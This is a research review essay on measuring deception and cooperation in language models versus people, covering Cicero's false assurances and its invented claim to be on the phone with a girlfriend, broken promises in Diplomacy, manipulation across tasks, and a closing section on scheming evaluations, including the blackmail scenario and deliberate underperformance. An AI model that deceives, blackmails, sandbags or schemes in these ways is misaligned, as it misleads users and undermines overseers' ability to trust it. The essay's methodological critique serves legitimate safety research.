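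The order of the messages rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that Cicero made a sincere promise and changed its plan later. But it doesn't quite prove premeditation. Cicero recomputed its plan at every message, so the plan could have shifted toward England and back. Or the language model could have written a promise that contradicted the plan, and the filter could have missed it. A record of Cicero's intents at each message would show whether it already planned to break the promise when it made it.

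Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to pursue a goal other than the truth, and they say this doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals. Cicero gave England a false assurance while organizing the attack, so the example fits their definition if it is part of a regular pattern. Their claim that Cicero "never intended to keep" the commitment is about its internal state, which the transcript doesn't show.

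The second group of examples is broken deals. Playing France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterward proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. The attack on Russia disproves the claim that Cicero never backstabbed, because its planner chose the attack. Neither case shows that Cicero was lying when it made the agreement, since the transcripts would look the same if it had changed its plan later.

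Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. The reply is poor evidence of Cicero's motive, because Brown and colleagues report that the language model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of moves. It may just be what a person would typically say after a betrayal.

The third example is an invented excuse. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The statement is false, and no change of plan can explain it. But intents contain only moves, so the planner can't have chosen this lie to gain an advantage. People often discussed their personal lives in the training games, and Brown and colleagues knew that the model tended to invent details about its own. They blocked about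 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The excuse shows that Cicero could mislead someone into thinking it was human. The experiment also misled players in this way, by not telling them about Cicero.

These examples don't show how often Cicero deceived people. It sent 5,277 messages in the league, so it could have sent dozens of false ones and still been "largely honest".

### Two dozen games with people who knew

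*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured those rates in 24 new games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and played for more than 200 hours. They came from online Diplomacy forums, received at least $70 per game and knew they would face a machine. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn.

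People marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a suspected lie. Cicero couldn't mark its own lies, so the researchers also built a program that extracted promised moves from messages and checked them against the sender's final orders. They call a mismatch a broken commitment. The table gives all rates except persuasion as shares of messages.

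| Sender and recipient | Sender marked as lie | Recipient suspected a lie | Broken commitment | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5.3% | – | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | – | 14.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | – | – | 0.6% | 7.0% |

The first column differs from the published figures because it divides the lies told to Cicero and to people by the number of messages sent to each. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people lied to Cicero in 3.7% of messages and to other people in 0.6%, but they divided both counts by all the messages that people sent. People sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to one another, so the 273 lies to Cicero and 45 lies to people mean that people lied to Cicero nearly three times as often, not six times as the published percentages imply.

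People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, but they were only slightly better than chance at spotting one another's lies. They caught five of the 45 lies that other people told them, while someone who suspected 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about three. The second column therefore measures how much people distrusted Cicero, and that distrust may have come more from its being a machine than from what it wrote.

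The broken commitments are better evidence. Cicero broke its word to people about half as often per message as people broke theirs to one another. But experts checked 39 mismatches that the program had flagged and found that only 20 were real. Some errors arose because the program treated short replies such as "Sure" as promises of specific moves. If people wrote more of these replies than Cicero did, the method would exaggerate how often people broke their word. The program also missed promises of alliance that didn't mention a particular move.

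The two ways of counting human deception pick out mostly different messages. In a sample of 1,611 messages, senders marked 75 as lies and experts identified 16, with only three in both groups. Some of the disagreement comes from people doing what Cicero did. For instance, a person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. This message would count as a broken promise but not as an admitted lie.

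### Did Cicero win by talking?

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it had played only as well as the people. Its advantage is clearer in the supply center counts, where its average was higher than the human average for all seven powers. Its lead was smallest as Italy (4.1 to 3.9) and largest as Austria (7.9 to 1.0).

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether this came from persuasion by asking people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation and logging Cicero's intents for comparison. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient made the suggested move without having planned it beforehand. People and Cicero both made suggestions in roughly 8% of their messages, but people's suggestions to other people succeeded almost twice as often as Cicero's.

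Cicero's suggestions might have worked better if its opponents had believed it was human, so its weaker persuasion may not mean that it argued badly. Opponents became fairly good at identifying it during the game, and in 42 survey responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, compared with 17% for the machines. Cicero still won, with less help from persuasion than people had.

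A separate experiment with 180 games among copies of Cicero supports the same conclusion. Three copies in each game could send messages and the other four were silent. Some of the talking copies used ordinary language, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Copies that sent either kind of meaningful message did not do significantly better than those that sent random ones. The better of the two kinds added 0.2 supply centers, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

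The evidence that Cicero won by tactics is therefore fairly strong, but copies of Cicero may ignore talk that would sway a person. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which Cicero would play against people with its messages restricted to moves.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to label eight tactics, including reasoning, apologies and compliments, in archived games between people. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more supply centers in the same year. Discussing moves had the strongest link with gains, but it accounted for only about 6% of the variation. The link may also reflect skill, because Brown and colleagues found that the top-rated players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. Language models used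 a different mix of tactics from people, though training on human messages brought them closer. The study didn't measure whether people or models kept their promises.

### How often people lie to each other

The people in the mixed games played mostly against machines, which isn't ordinary Diplomacy. A better source for the human lying rate is a set of 12 human-only games that Denis Peskov and colleagues published in 2020, in which players marked their own lies. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 842 lies among the 17,289 messages in that set, or 4.9%.

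That is close to the 5.3% rate at which people lied to Cicero and well above the 2.0% rate at which they lied to one another in the mixed games. People may therefore have been unusually honest with each other rather than unusually dishonest with Cicero, perhaps because the few humans in a game full of machines saw one another as allies. The comparison is rough because the figures for the mixed games use a somewhat broader definition of a lie.

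Only 286 of the 842 lies were about moves. The others included false excuses, feigned loyalty and many with no specific category. A program that compares promised moves with actual ones can't detect most of these. We therefore can't infer from Cicero's low rate of broken commitments whether its lie rate would be above or below 4.9% if someone could mark its lies as the human players marked theirs.

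### General-purpose models without people

Cicero needed a specially trained language model and a separate planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves, so that ordinary language models can play the full game. No people took part. The model under test always played France, and copies of a small open model, Devstral-Small, usually played the other six powers.

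To measure reliability, the researchers examined eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o found the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types, and another checked the promises against the next set of orders. The models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises on average.

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi-K2 |
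|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Not to attack each other | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| To attack together | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| To support a unit | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

The mix of promises each model made explains little of the gap between Gemini and Kimi-K2 in how often they broke them. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

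Duffy and colleagues call these betrayal rates and suggest that models break the promises that would limit them most. But the two types of promise that models broke most often are the hardest to carry out. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while supporting an ally requires a correctly written order. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were often among them. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these betrayals were probably mistakes. The judge, GPT-4o, was also not fully consistent. Three runs on the same 50 messages, with different randomness settings, agreed 84% of the time.

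Duffy and colleagues also tested deception by instruction, in an experiment where a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers. Lying worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, and so did a sincere apology. All six powers were copies of Mistral Small, so the result shows how one small model responds to lies. People might respond very differently.

Talking may even have hurt the performance of one of the stronger players, OpenAI's o3. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's good relations with its neighbors made it less likely to take their territory, so they ran the same games without messages. o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi-K2 in those games, a significant difference, but only 0.65 points higher in games with messages, which could easily be chance. This fits their explanation, but o3's lead would also have grown without messages if talking had helped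 Kimi-K2 instead of hurting o3.

Broken promises were far more common here than in the games with Cicero, but the two studies count different things. Duffy and colleagues report broken promises as a share of all promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues report them as a share of all messages, most of which contain no promise about a move. If people made a checkable promise in one message out of 30 (an invented figure) and broke 40% of those promises, 1.3% of their messages would contain a broken promise, which is about the rate that Wongkamjan and colleagues found. People in those games could therefore have been as unreliable as the language models. In the smaller conquest game that O'Neill and colleagues ran, human players broke about a third of their agreements.

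## Experiments that test the comparison itself: wording, stakes, familiarity and role-play

Most of the studies so far gave a model one set of instructions and reported how it behaved. If slightly different instructions would have changed the result, that result depends on the prompt as much as on the model. Some researchers have tested this by keeping a game the same and changing its description, the stakes or the role the model is asked to play.

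### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave each copy a persona, in this case a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff. The researchers wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bulleted list.

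They also described the two choices in standard game-theory terms, in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") and in terms of risk, and varied how the prompt presented the earlier rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced. Differences in italics were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
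|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the choices | 19.3 | 3.3 | *9.0* | 8.8 |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | *2.7* | *13.8* | *1.0* |

Part of GPT-5.2's swing arose because the two copies reacted to each other. Against four simple programs, switching from prose to bullets changed its cooperation by only 27 points on average. Claude and Gemini also changed more against copies of themselves than against the programs, while DeepSeek changed less.

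A companion paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives payoffs that help explain this. Against a program that always cooperates, a player earns 3 points per round for cooperating and 5 for defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with prose, the largest gap possible, so it must have defected in nearly every round with the table and cooperated in nearly every round with prose. With bullets it earned 1.46 points less per round than with the table, so it defected in about 27% of rounds. Unlike the program, another copy of GPT-5.2 could retaliate, and when two copies played each other with bullets, they defected 77% of the time.

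In Anwar and Georgalos's laboratory games, GPT-5.2 cooperated on its first move about 90% of the time or more. That result holds for their instructions, but the audit gives little reason to expect the same with a differently written prompt. However, the audit tested only three layouts, and every persona included an instruction to maximize payoff, so the model's behavior might be steadier without a persona.

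Researchers can also use personas to change a model's choices deliberately. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, told GPT-3.5 to play cooperative, competitive, altruistic or selfish characters. Its choices followed these descriptions to some extent, more clearly in a one-shot dictator game than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A study that assigns a character and then reports how generous the model was may therefore be measuring the effect of the assigned character.

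### How far wording moves people

Human choices depend on wording as well. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) describes six dictator games in which people could give away either everything or nothing. The games differed only in the verb used to describe the available actions. When the verb was "boost", 5% of people made the altruistic choice. When it was "steal", 29% made the altruistic choice, which was not to steal.

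GPT-5.2's cooperation varied by 19 points depending on how the choices were described, slightly less than that 24-point difference. The games are too different for a close comparison, but GPT-5.2's response to moral language doesn't look unusually strong.

The effect of layout is harder to excuse, because a bulleted list and a paragraph are supposed to mean the same thing. People would presumably cooperate about equally often after reading either one, but Ye and colleagues tested only models. They accept that human studies are also sensitive to design, but argue that other fields have routine ways of checking for this and that simulations with language models need their own.

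Some of the difference in size may come from counting one model many times. When the wording changes, some people switch and others don't, so the average moves part of the way. Copies of one model are more likely to switch together, which can move the average from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

### Different tasks, different rankings

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks. In one task, a seller answers a buyer's questions about a product that may have known defects. In another, a debater argues for a false claim in front of three jurors. Within each task, the researchers varied whether the instructions demanded honesty or permitted manipulation, how strong the incentives were and how useful manipulation would be.

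The models' rankings for manipulation hardly agreed across the first five tasks, which is evidence against some models being generally more manipulative than others. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least as a seller. In the sixth task, sorting an inbox, Claude almost never hid emails from its user, even when its instructions permitted manipulation, but it ranked in the middle of the group in the debate, sales and committee tasks.

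This is good evidence against a strong tendency that appears in every task, but it can't rule out a modest one. With only six models, the correlation between two rankings must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of the ten pairs came close in either direction.

The scores also measure different things. The debate score depends on how far the jurors' beliefs moved, so it partly reflects ability. The public goods score is the share of tokens the model kept, which needn't involve deceiving anyone. There is no particular reason to expect a persuasive debater to be a free rider as well. Zaman and colleagues also ranked the models in the condition that permitted manipulation, so the rankings might differ if the models hadn't been told they could manipulate.

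People aren't very consistent across games either. Kovacs and colleagues found a link between people's giving in the dictator game and their transfers in the trust game, but it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.36. Zaman and colleagues tested no people, so their results can't show whether models are less consistent than people across the same tasks.

The factor that most affected manipulation also differed between tasks. It was product quality in sales, the instructions in the public goods task, and the penalty for lying in bargaining. An experiment that varied only the instructions would have found a large effect in the public goods task and a small one in sales.

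### Stakes that exist only in the prompt

A person who honestly reports a low die roll gives up real money, but a model gains nothing by lying, so neither an honest report nor a lie shows how it would respond to temptation.

The effect of money on people varies between tasks, so we can't correct for a model's lack of pay by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Johnson and Mislin found that people send more in trust games when every choice counts for pay, and Gneezy found that people lie more when they have more to gain. But a review cited by Zhu and colleagues found that payment has little effect on average bargaining behavior.

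Stating a payoff in the prompt changes what many models do. In Zaman and colleagues' bargaining task, two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. If both state a value of 10, they get 50 tokens each. If one states 30 instead, it gets 75. The researchers subtracted 0, 80 or 250 points from a player that misstated its value. The highest penalty was more than the whole prize, so a player couldn't gain by lying.

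The five reasoning models lied less as the penalty rose. The sixth model, Llama, hardly changed, though its lack of reasoning may not be why. Taylor and Bergen's experiment also suggests that incentives affect how often models lie, since most of the models they tested misstated their moves more often when a lie could benefit them.

These models evidently use the stated payoffs to choose a move, but they may not be tempted by them. A student taking an exam can work out that a $250 fine makes a crime unprofitable without being afraid of the fine.

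Researchers can lower the stakes for people more easily than they can raise them for a model. They could give one group of people the same hypothetical instructions as the model and have a second group play for real money. If the unpaid group behaved like the model and the paid group didn't, money would probably explain much of the difference between models and people.

### Games the models have read about

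Textbooks and thousands of papers describe the classic games, so a model may have learned the expected answer or the typical human one. This could explain why o1-mini applied the single-round solution to a ten-round trust game.

Capraro and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4 had memorized particular results. They collected the instructions for 108 dictator game experiments from 12 countries and asked GPT-4 to predict how a thousand people would choose in each. If it had memorized published results, its predictions should have been more accurate for heavily cited studies and for those published before its training data ended in 2021. Neither citations nor publication date made a significant difference to its accuracy.

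GPT-4's errors also suggest that it wasn't repeating published averages. In the 94 standard games, it predicted an average gift of 42.4%, but people gave 30.6% on average. Engel's figure of about 28% had been in print for ten years by 2021. Where the full distribution of human choices was available, GPT-4 predicted that 21.6% of people would give everything away, but 8.5% did.

These results are evidence against GPT-4 having remembered the numbers, but not against its familiarity with the game. GPT-4 could have recognized a new dictator game as easily as an old one and relied on general knowledge of how people play such games. For example, it correctly predicted that fewer people give when they can also take money from the other player, a pattern that earlier studies had established. It was also predicting people's choices, which is a different task from making its own.

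A more direct approach is to disguise the game. Akata and colleagues found that renaming the options made little difference to GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma, but a table of payoffs is easy to recognize whatever the labels are. Phelps and Russell summarize an experiment by Lorè and colleagues that used cover stories. GPT-4 cooperated at the maximum rate when the story was about friends chatting, and at the minimum rate when it was about chief executives, industry leaders discussing the environment, or coworkers competing for a promotion. In those three stories, GPT-4 may have recognized the prisoner's dilemma and given the textbook answer, or it may have learned that rivals don't cooperate.

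Some researchers have instead invented games, such as the room-choosing game by Casey and colleagues and the small war game by O'Neill and colleagues. Models misled one another in both, so they can deceive even when the game isn't a famous one. But these games can't show whether an even split in the dictator game is a memorized answer. Testing that would require both models and people to play a disguised game with the same payoffs as the dictator game. People need to be included because they recognize games too. Many of the players in the archived data that Mei and colleagues used were students on a platform for economics classes.

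### What people expect from a model that acts for them

So far, the standard for a model has been what people do. But when someone lets a model divide money for them, other people may judge the split by a different standard than if that person had chosen it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with representative samples from Britain and the United States.

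In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated the social appropriateness of 11 ways to split £10 in a dictator game. They could earn a bonus by giving the rating that most others gave, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their private opinion. For half of them, the dictator was a person, and for the other half, it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

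Both groups rated the even split as the most appropriate, but the model received lower ratings for eight of the 11 splits. The largest gap, for giving £4, was about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, roughly what would result if three in ten participants had lowered their rating by one step. The gap for an even split was almost as large, so people weren't objecting only to selfish splits by the model.

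The human dictator decided in person, while the model decided for someone who had delegated the choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters objected to the machine or to the delegation. A third group could rate a dictator who had delegated the choice to another person, which would separate the two.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Overall, they considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from a person. The difference was significant only for offers of at least 6 out of 10. They rated rejecting a low offer about equally appropriate whether it came from a model or a person. When a model rejected an offer on someone's behalf, participants judged it much as they judged a person who did so.

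A model that splits money evenly therefore follows the human norm but may still get less approval than a person who does the same. These ratings also give no reason to want a delegate that accepts every offer, as GPT-4o did when it accepted $1 out of $100 every time.

### Control conditions for claims about scheming

The same problem of interpretation arises in tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users don't want. In the best-known scenario, a model acting as a company's assistant reads in an email that an employee is having an affair, and can use this to blackmail him. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2025) argue that such tests often lack necessary control conditions.

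They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without checking how often apt combinations would appear by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee could use language, later reviewed recordings of its sessions systematically. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted.

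Summerfield and colleagues argue that an experiment on scheming has to rule out simpler explanations, though they don't claim that models can't scheme. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did. This could be strategic underperformance, but the model could also have been following instructions. In other experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and count it as scheming if it sometimes abandons the assigned one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version, in which researchers tell the model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and measure how often it switches.

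They also compare a model to an actor who can convincingly play a gangster. The gangster's behavior on stage is weak evidence of how the actor will behave at home. In the blackmail study, the researchers put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching the goal, so the result may not apply to ordinary use.

The best reply is that many of these tests look for failures, which doesn't require a control group. If a company claims that its model will never blackmail anyone, one clear case disproves the claim. Comparing the model to an actor is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the assistant that users deal with is itself a character the model plays, and if that character blackmailed someone, what lies behind it would matter little to the victim.

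Summerfield and colleagues accept that single cases can reveal risks, but argue that without repetition nobody can tell a pattern from an accident, just as one bad line call doesn't prove that a tennis player cheats. The two positions are compatible if researchers claim only what they tested. A single case can show that a failure is possible, but researchers need a rate and something to compare it with to claim that models are inclined to scheme.

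Some tests already include controls. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares models told to pursue a goal because "nothing else matters" with models given only the goal. One test removes the goal as well. In Apollo's earlier work, several models deliberately underperformed to protect their abilities even without an assigned goal, which is hard to explain as following an instruction to pursue one.

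The online essay *scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports that scheming stayed near zero in three models when a researcher varied how strongly the prompt stated the goal and whether anyone monitored the model's reasoning. But it also describes a detector that missed a plainly visible response, so a rate near zero may partly reflect what the detector can't recognize.

Summerfield and colleagues ask for better controls on the model's task but don't propose putting people in the scenarios. Testing people could show whether they take sabotage more seriously than the model does, which the dessert test alone can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model drops its assigned goal in 20% of runs, whether the conflict is about dessert or involves disabling a safety system. By itself, this suggests that the model handles conflicting instructions badly. If people given the same two tasks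 switched desserts 20% of the time but disabled the safety system only 2% of the time, the comparison would also show that people treated sabotage as more serious than switching desserts and the model didn't.

Köbis and colleagues gave people and models the same instructions to cheat, which showed that such a comparison is practical. A human version of the blackmail scenario would be harder to run, because participants would know that no real job or marriage was at risk. A model might also treat the scenario as fiction, so researchers would have to vary how realistic it seemed to both. If many people chose blackmail, it would be harder to argue that the behavior was peculiar to machines, though the model would be no safer to deploy.
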